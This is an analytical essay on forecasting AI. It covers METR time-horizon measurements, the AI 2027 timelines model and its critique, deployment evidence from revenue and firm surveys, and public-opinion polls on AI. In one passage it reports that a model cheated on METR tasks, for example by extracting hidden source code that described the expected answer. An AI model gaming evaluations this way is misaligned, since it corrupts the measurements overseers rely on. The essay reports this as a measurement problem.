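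The Claude Opus 4.6 result looked like a jump to many people because its estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. On a trend that doubles every 131 days, that is a little over four months of progress in two months, which is fast but far less than the ten years that AI Impacts required. Forecasters should expect occasional surprises of this size but give very little probability to a leap of several years in one release.

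### The AI 2027 model and titotal's critique

Causal models try to account for AI speeding up its own development, which trends and base rates leave out. The AI 2027 team published two such models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's 80% horizon until it reaches a threshold, adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and speeds up research as the AI improves. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of human work, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months. The program draws values for the uncertain inputs thousands of times and reports the spread of dates.

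A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The main target was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% probability to growth that is faster than exponential even before AI starts helping with research. In this version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the initial doubling time is T and each doubling shortens it by a fraction α, then n doublings take

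T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) ÷ α

As n grows without limit, this approaches T ÷ α. The model used 4.5 months for T and 0.1 for α, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Shrinking doubling times also make the choice of threshold matter little. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is ten years, about 80 times Jurkovic's 1.5 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would take 45 months to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold and 73 months to get to Lifland's, a gap of 28 months. With shrinking doubling times, it would take 29 and 37 months, a gap of eight months.

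Lifland and Kokotajlo argue in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that the nanosecond test should not change only the starting horizon. They think doublings become easier because the AI is more capable, so an AI with a far shorter horizon should also start with a far longer doubling time. Adjusting both shifts the whole curve to later dates. This answers the nanosecond case well, but it doesn't provide a way to measure α, which the original model fixed at 10% with no uncertainty.

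Their case for the curve is mostly conceptual. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines the horizon relative to people. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends mainly on planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over between tasks better than the specialised knowledge that separates one-minute from two-minute tasks.

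titotal objects that the curve gets absurd before it gets infinite. With the original inputs, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, too little time for much more computing power or data to arrive. Nor do the historical data demand such a curve. Kwa and colleagues found that a plain exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that also reaches infinity at a finite date. So the dispute turns on whether an argument about very long tasks should affect a forecast for tasks of hours or weeks. Lifland's own guess is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months, and he concedes that the formula is probably too aggressive at short horizons.

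The critique also led to the discovery of an error in how the model calculated AI's effect on research speed. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times its normal speed, which makes no sense if normal means research without AI help. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed added by AI, but the code interpolated the total speed. With multipliers of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, research halfway through should have gone 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this made the median date nine months later.

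AI 2027 included a graph with a curve drawn through METR's data, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of it as new AI models came out. No version of the timelines model had produced that curve. The graph on the website put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest AI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fit the curve badly. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the timelines model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the curve was not representative of the model's runs, and the team apologised. The graph was arguably worse than the coding error, because readers who saw new results land near the curve thought they were seeing a test of the forecast.

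Kokotajlo and Lifland paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Those corrections, and a few the forecasters made themselves, moved the simpler model's median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe such revisions as normal in a young field and note that 30% is still a serious possibility. Both points are fair, but the original forecast should have had wider error bars, given that its probability fell by nearly half after two outsiders checked it.

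titotal's broader complaint would survive any bug fix. The critique shows six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if the forecaster has a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part and said it would have been at home on their own blog. They disagree about what follows. titotal wants people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and not to base life decisions on models without strong evidence. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that everyone who chooses a career is already acting on some guess about AI, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

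### The AI Futures Model

The team's replacement, the AI Futures Model, came out at the end of December 2025. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the human coders at a leading AI company. The model gets there in a loop:

1. Spending on chips and improvements in software together determine "effective compute", the amount of computing power that would give the same result without the software improvements.
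2. More effective compute lengthens the time horizon. Each doubling needs about 8% less additional effective compute than the last, in Lifland's median estimate, though this number is now uncertain in the model.
3. A longer horizon means AI does more of the coding. When the horizon passes a threshold, the automated coder exists.
4. Faster coding lets researchers run experiments sooner, which improves the software and returns the loop to its first step.

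The loop will not necessarily keep accelerating, because experiments also need chips and good ideas become harder to find. If researchers spend half their time coding and half waiting for experiments, AI that makes the coding instantaneous only doubles the speed of research. In the model, after the automated coder arrives, AI therefore gradually takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

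There was little direct evidence on this speed-up until METR published some on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

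METR also polled Anthropic employees informally, and those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Self-reports like this are easy to inflate. Even if the figure is accurate, research could be going only twice as fast, for the same reason that instantaneous coding no more than doubles its speed in the example above. A forecaster who treats employees' productivity gains as the speedup in research will get dates that are far too early.

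The 1.9 estimate has weaknesses too. It treats a point on the index as the same amount of progress at every level, which is a convention. A single company can also accelerate by catching up with its rivals. And Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, including much of the evidence METR found most convincing. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, which may explain why Epoch AI's public series looks steadier, but it also means that outsiders can't check the most important data.

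### Measuring models that finish the test

The measurements behind these forecasts are becoming less reliable. Since May 2026, METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails, but the best models now complete many of the longest ones. All three answers in the worked example, 22, 45 and 124 hours, are above the 16-hour limit, so we could not have used these tasks to determine which was right.

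Cheating by models makes estimates of their time horizons less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

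An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. A model attempts twenty 16-hour tasks, solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40% and its horizon is about 11 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figures are 70% and 37 hours, and if the grader drops those attempts, they are 57% and 21 hours. These horizons use the simple rule that the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task length. A forecasting question about METR's results should therefore specify how to treat cheating. It should also specify which version of the task suite counts, because METR has published a horizon for OpenAI's o3 of 94 minutes on the original suite and 121 on the revised one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's paper, gives about 110.

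METR has begun to rely on other kinds of tests. In September METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

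Critics had said that METR's tasks were too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human comparison rests on a small, biased sample. Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or limited resources. The average score was 3.2, and each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. Yet models had improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it. However, no task scored above 8, and writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the result may not extend to real research.

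Data from inside the AI companies could settle how fast AI is progressing, but so far they conflict. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI on real research. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Naam's finding also concerns real tasks, whereas METR's concerns benchmark scores.

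The superhuman coder in AI 2027 only has to write code, and coding is where the trends are strongest and easiest to check. The scenario's later steps, in which AI takes over the rest of the research within months, depend on choosing good research directions, and AI was weak at similar kinds of judgment in METR's newest tests. A forecaster can reasonably give the coder an early date and still allow much more time than the scenario does for the later steps.

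## Evidence for how fast AI is deployed

An AI system can do well on every test in the last section and still have few customers, because firms have to find a use for it, pay for it and change how they work. Forecasts of deployment therefore need separate evidence. Scenarios often conflate four measures of deployment that can change at very different rates: revenue, the number of users, the share of firms using AI, and the effect on output or jobs.

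### Four measures

Revenue has grown fastest. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a regulatory filing described in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was about thirteen times that of the same period in 2025. OpenAI is privately held, so its figures mostly come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one anonymous source and notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

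OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day. Revenue can also grow with hardly any new users. Anthropic's filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks and found that 22% of them used AI in July 2026, up from 18% in November 2025. Other surveys give far higher figures. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 78% of the American firms used AI, according to the Japanese news site @IT, in *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026). A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses put the share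 at 86%, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but everyone surveyed had attended a Goldman Sachs business programme.

Much of the gap arises because the surveys cover different firms and define AI use differently. The Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks and includes very small firms. The NBER survey counts any AI technology, and larger firms in that survey were more likely to use AI. A forecast that "most firms will use AI by 2027" had already come true according to the NBER survey, but the Census Bureau found that fewer than a quarter of firms used AI, so the resolution rule has to specify which survey to use.

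Effects on output and jobs have been the slowest to appear. In the NBER survey, over 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected employment between 2023 and 2025, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners using AI said it had not changed their headcount, while 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. These figures are based on executives' impressions. A manager may not notice a gain of 1%, but a large effect across many firms would be hard to miss.

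### The S-curve and the Bass model

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of people to reach. The simplest formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

F(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

F is the share that has adopted by time t, L is the share that will ever adopt, r is the growth rate and m is the date when adoption reaches half of L. If L is 100%, the odds of having adopted, F ÷ (1 − F), grow by the same percentage every year, so two measurements are enough to draw the whole curve.

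Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 that explains where the S comes from. Among people who will eventually adopt but haven't yet, the rate of adoption at any moment is

p + q × F(t)

where F is now the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. The constant p is the effect of outside influences such as advertising, and q is the effect of other people having adopted. Solving the equation gives

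F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann collected 213 published estimates in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (1990). The estimates averaged 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 for q. A product with those values reaches half its market in about six and a half years. If p is close to zero, the Bass curve approximates a logistic curve with r equal to q.

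Whole economies have usually taken longer to adopt new technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, although they adopted newer technologies sooner. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes a further delay. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and about half around 1920. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came when they rebuilt their factories with a motor on each machine.

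### When half of American firms will use AI

The Census figures can be used to estimate when half of firms will use AI. The odds of a firm using AI were 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.220 in November 2025 and 0.22 ÷ 0.78 = 0.282 in July 2026. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore rose from −1.516 to −1.266, or 0.0313 a month. It is zero when adoption is 50%. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will reach zero in 1.266 ÷ 0.0313, or about 40 months, which is November 2029.

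A rate of 0.0313 a month is 0.38 a year, the same as the average q in the 1990 review. By this measure, AI is spreading through American firms at about the pace of an ordinary new product.

The date is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The table repeats the calculation with small illustrative errors in the two measurements, then with a different ceiling and a different starting question.

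| November 2025 | July 2026 | What changed | Half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 22% | Nothing | November 2029 |
| 17.5% | 22.5% | Half-point errors | Early 2029 |
| 18.5% | 21.5% | Half-point errors | Early 2031 |
| 17% | 23% | One-point errors | Late 2028 |
| 19% | 21% | One-point errors | Mid-2033 |
| 18% | 22% | Only 60% of firms ever adopt | Spring 2031 |
| 11% | 22% | First figure from an older question | Mid-2027 |

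An error of one point in each survey moves the forecast date by up to four years because the total rise was only four points. More surveys will shrink that error. The ceiling is harder to estimate because early data fit a curve that levels off at 60% about as well as one that rises to 100%. If the ceiling is 45%, adoption will never reach the forecast level.

The last row shows the effect of overlooking a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms had used AI "in producing goods and services", and late in 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the older question to estimate that 11% of Americans worked at firms using AI, weighting firms by number of employees. Treating that 11% and the later 22% as one series would make adoption seem to double in eight months and bring the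 date forward by more than two years.

The older question also showed a different trend. Its 11% was a percentage point lower than before, and use had fallen sharply at businesses with over 250 employees. A forecaster who saw only that series would have expected adoption to stall, but adoption as measured by the new question rose over the next eight months. The fall may have been noise, or firms may have been using AI more for office work than for production. The two series didn't overlap for long enough to tell which.

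### Self-driving cars came late

In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021. In 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its system. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

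Waymo, a sister company of Google, did better but still fell far behind its plans. In March 2018 it announced an order for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, which it said could serve a million trips a day. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, or about 57,000 a day.

These forecasts were mostly wrong about when the technology would be ready. A car that handles 99% of trips still needs a human driver, and engineers spent years on the rare situations it couldn't handle. Once Waymo's cars could work without a driver, its service grew quickly, from 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to 400,000 in February 2026. Companies also have a reason to announce early dates, which attract investors and staff. A forecaster should therefore treat a company's launch date for its own product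 as closer to a best case than a median.

### Revenue forecasts came in low

People who had learned from self-driving cars to distrust optimistic dates could easily have underestimated AI companies' revenue. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast, and this error is the product of two factors of almost equal size. The survey's outdated starting value accounts for a factor of 1.36. Underestimated growth accounts for the other factor, 1.40, because the median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value while revenue grew 4.75-fold.

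Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, which was not far off for the largest company, OpenAI. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and it grew by a factor of 3.6 to about $20 billion a year later. The other two companies' combined revenue grew from roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. A forecaster who applies one growth rate to the total will miss the effect of this faster growth, because the smaller companies make up more of the total each month. Forecasting each company separately would have helped, though few people would have guessed tenfold growth for any of them.

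Correcting a forecast by using the latest growth rate can make it too high. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. At that rate, third-quarter revenue would have been $28 billion, but the company reported $17 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company returned to an operating loss. Still, even the slower growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 over a year.

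OpenAI's own forecast, by contrast, was too high, even though the company has much better data than any outside forecaster. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), it ended November 2026 at $50 billion in annualized revenue, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter and about the same as two months before. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, so revenue may have understated the growth in use of its products.

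Even past revenue can be uncertain. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Reuters reported $50 billion for the same month, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The definition may explain part of the difference. OpenAI adds its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage, which isn't quite the same as multiplying a month's revenue by twelve. A question about revenue is safer if it relies on audited accounts, which exist for at least one leading AI company after Anthropic's stock market listing.

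### AI 2027's figures for revenue and valuation

*AI 2027* did better than the survey on revenue. It predicted that the leading company would have $18 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It also predicted that companies would reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.

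For 2026 the result depends on which company stands for OpenBrain.

| Claim for 2026 | AI 2027 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | $35 billion | About $35 billion expected | $33 billion in nine months |
| Annualized revenue | $55 billion | $50 billion at the end of November | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) |
| Valuation | $2.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | About $2.2 trillion in early December |

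CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. If that holds, the scenario's $35 billion was almost exactly right for OpenAI. Anthropic would finish the year at about $50 billion even if it stopped growing after September.

OpenBrain is the scenario's leading AI company, and Anthropic now leads by revenue. Compared with Anthropic's figures, the scenario's revenue claims were too low and its valuation claim has so far been too high. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its initial offering price and about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). The table's figure of $2.2 trillion uses a later share price, which Hindustan Times reports was 45% above the offer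 price. A valuation is partly a forecast of future revenue and can change by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day, so a miss of this size is weak evidence about deployment. Revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful, but neither measures how much the rest of the economy has changed.

### Will AI speed up its own adoption?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that large economic effects will take decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new AI methods, building products, individuals adopting those products, and the slower changes in organisations and laws needed to make good use of them. Better models speed up the first stages, but the last is limited by how fast people and institutions change. It is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars.

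They are also unimpressed by how quickly people took up chatbots. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The newer surveys also found limited use. Executives in the NBER survey used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and only 15% of businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations.

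The main reply is that AI can help firms adopt it. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, but a firm today can use an AI model over its existing internet connection. An AI agent could then read the firm's documents, connect its old databases and train its staff. If agents become good enough to work like remote employees, firms may not need to reorganise much, since they already know how to give work to a new employee.

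Anthropic shows how extensively a firm can deploy AI. According to Financial Express, its own model, Claude, made more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. But Anthropic may be very atypical, because it has two advantages that a hospital or an insurer lacks: its staff understand the tools unusually well, and programmers can run tests to catch many errors before they do harm.

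I would expect the dispute to turn on what holds adoption back. If it is mostly the labour of integration, better AI will remove it. If managers, regulators and customers need time to decide what they trust and who is liable for mistakes, better AI will help much less. Several kinds of data would help tell these apart:

- **The growth rate on the logistic curve.** At the present rate, the Census Bureau should find about 29% of firms using AI in July 2027. If AI is speeding up its own adoption enough to double the rate, the figure should be about 37%.
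- **Time to integrate.** If agents do the work, firms that first bought AI in 2026 should integrate it faster than similar firms that began in 2024.
- **Hours of use.** Narayanan and Kapoor's case would weaken if AI came to assist with a large share of working hours within a few years, especially outside software.
- **Output.** Executives in the NBER survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over 2026–2028, as Klement describes in *High hopes* (2026). They also expect it to cut employment by 0.7%, according to @IT. Gains several times larger would favour the faster view.

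The Census test is easy to run, but it counts a firm as an adopter if it uses AI just once in two weeks. Measured adoption could therefore grow rapidly with almost no effect on output, so the other three tests matter more.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

A forecaster can keep this dispute separate from the one about AI progress by giving a probability for each speed of progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) collected probabilities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress from 401 members of the public, 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, and 38 people with very accurate forecasting records. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so the answers came before most of the revenue growth described above.

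In a hypothetical example, three people estimate the chance that US productivity growth will average over 3% a year in the early 2030s.

| | Chance of slow / moderate / rapid AI progress | Chance of fast growth under each | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 50% / 40% / 10% | 5% / 15% / 50% | 13.5% |
| AI researcher | 10% / 40% / 50% | 5% / 15% / 50% | 31.5% |
| Diffusion sceptic | 10% / 40% / 50% | 5% / 15% / 15% | 14% |

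The economist and the sceptic give nearly the same overall answer for different reasons, so a survey that collected only that answer would show them agreeing. If new benchmark results convinced both that progress will be rapid, the economist would go up to 50%, while the sceptic would barely move, to 15%.

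## What polls of public concern measure

In April 2026, 52% of American adults in one poll said they were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. In another poll that month, 1% named technology as the country's most important problem. Both results can be right, because people can fear AI and still worry more about prices or immigration.

### Concern, expected harm, regulation and salience

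Concern is the share of people who tell a pollster that AI worries them or will do harm. Perceived probability of harm is how likely respondents think a specific outcome is, such as mass job losses or human extinction. Support for regulation is the share who want the government to do more about AI. Salience is the share who name AI, unprompted, as the country's most important problem.

Pew Research Center (2026) has measured concern since 2021 by asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a telephone poll on whether AI will do more good or more harm. Quinnipiac repeated the question in March 2026, and Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* gives the results. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans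 say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the speed of AI development. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about the risk of extinction the same month. The salience figures come from *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running record of its monthly question.

| Answer | Poll | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
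| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | No earlier figure | 64% (October 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | No earlier figure | 33% (October 2026) |
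| The government does too little to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | No earlier figure | 69% (April 2025) |
| Technology is the most important problem | Gallup | Under 0.5% (October 2025) | 1% (September 2026) |

These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of probability. The 33% who see a high risk of extinction might put the chance at 5% or at 50%, since people disagree about what counts as high.

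We also can't tell from people's fear of AI which policy they want. In a September 2026 poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Americans preferred to slow it down, although most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But CBS News (2026) found in May that two-thirds of Americans didn't expect government policy to make sure people use AI appropriately.

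### The measures don't rise together

Pew's measure of concern rose by 2 points between summer 2025 and summer 2026. Quinnipiac's measure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and salience stayed at 1% or less throughout. A forecaster who assumed that any one of these measures represented the overall trend in public concern would have been wrong about the other two.

Some of the gap between Pew's and Quinnipiac's results may come from their methods, so comparing surveys by the same pollster gives better evidence. Pew found that concern among Americans aged 30 and over rose mainly between 2021 and 2023. But the share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs was still rising between 2024 and 2026, and Pew found that rise in most age groups.

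Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports a similar comparison, based on a web survey of 3,152 adults. Trust in AI was low and had barely changed in a year, but people had become less optimistic about AI's effect on jobs, productivity and the economy. Over the same year, the share who considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68%.

American results also can't stand in for opinion elsewhere. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern overall in Gallup's survey of 37 countries, but that worry was high in Western countries. The US looks more typical in the salience of AI. Across the 107 countries and areas in Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), people mostly named the economy, work, governance and safety as the most important problem.

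### Did concern rise between 2025 and 2026?

Pew's 2025 figure of 50% came from about 5,000 people, and its 2026 figure of 52% came from 3,488. Each poll would have given a slightly different answer if Pew had happened to reach other people. For two independent random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.0000500 + 0.0000716), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 2-point rise is smaller than the margin, and the 95% interval for the true change runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 4.2. A rise is still more likely than a fall, but a forecaster shouldn't extend a line through these two points.

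The true margin is somewhat wider because pollsters give extra weight to people from groups they reached too rarely, which increases the effect of chance. Gallup includes this effect in its published margin, so it reports ±4 points for a sample of about 1,000 instead of the ±3.1 from the simple formula. Rounding adds uncertainty too, since the unrounded figures could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points apart.

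Larger changes easily pass this test. Pew's 15-point rise since 2021 would be far outside the margin of error even if the 2021 poll had interviewed only 1,000 people. Quinnipiac found an 11-point rise between 2025 and 2026. Its published margins for those years were 2.5 and 3.3 points, so the margin on the difference is 4.1 points, the square root of the sum of their squares.

A poll's margin of error covers only random sampling error. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 59% of people with household incomes below $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 30% of those above $200,000. A pollster who reached too few poor households and didn't correct for it would underestimate concern, and interviewing more people the same way wouldn't fix the error.

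### What Gallup's 1% can tell us

Between October 2025 and September 2026, Gallup reported 1% for "advancement of computers/technology" in December, April, August and September, and less than 0.5% (printed as an asterisk) in the other eight months. These values come from its running record and an April release (Gallup, 2026). The consecutive 1% results in August and September might look like the start of a rise.

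In a sample of 1,000, though, 1% is only ten people. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly five to eighteen people, or 0.5% to 1.8%. Gallup also rounds to whole percentages, so a reported 1% could mean five to fourteen people. Rounding therefore adds about as much uncertainty as sampling does. In a July 2026 release on a poll of 1,200 people, Gallup (2026) lists the weighted counts behind its percentages. An issue with a count of seven appears as 1%, while issues with a count of six appear as less than 0.5%.

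Suppose the share of Americans who would name technology stayed at 0.4% all year. A sample of 1,000 would contain four such people on average, but about 37% of samples would contain five or more, which rounds to 1%. We would then expect a reading of 1% in four or five months out of twelve. There were four such months, so the series is what a constant 0.4% would tend to produce.

Averaging the monthly results doesn't restore the precision lost when Gallup rounded them. The twelve-month average would be 0.17% if every result was at the bottom of its range and 0.83% if every result was at the top. The way asterisks are counted can therefore change the answer to a forecasting question. AI Digest's question about 2025 resolved at 0.625%, which is exactly the average of one 1% and three asterisks if each asterisk counts as 0.5%. If asterisks counted as zero, the answer would be 0.25%.

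None of this matters much for AI 2027's claim that 20% of Americans will name AI in October 2027. That would be 200 people in a sample of 1,000, with a margin of error of about 3 points after weighting. AI would have to be named about as often as inflation or the high cost of living was in November 2026, which was about 20% according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

### How the question affects the answer

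Small differences in what pollsters ask about can change a poll's result more than a year of changing opinion does. In April 2025, Quinnipiac asked the same people whether AI would do more good or harm in three areas. 44% expected more harm in day-to-day life, 54% in education and 24% in medical advances. An article could report any of these figures as the share of Americans who think AI is harmful.

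Questions about "jobs" and "your job" also get very different answers. In the same poll, 56% of adults thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 21% of workers were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. By March 2026, the share expecting fewer opportunities had risen to 70%. In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers feared for their own jobs, up 7 points from a year earlier, though Gallup's question covers technology in general. A scenario about angry workers who have lost their jobs, or expect to, should use the question about people's own jobs.

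The answer options also affect the results. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in 2026. Someone who goes from mildly to very worried can stay in that group if they also find AI exciting. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, although 18% gave no opinion in 2025. If Pew dropped its middle answer and those people split evenly, the share more concerned than excited would rise from 52% to about 70% without anyone changing their mind. The lack of a middle answer may be one reason Quinnipiac's figure moved more.

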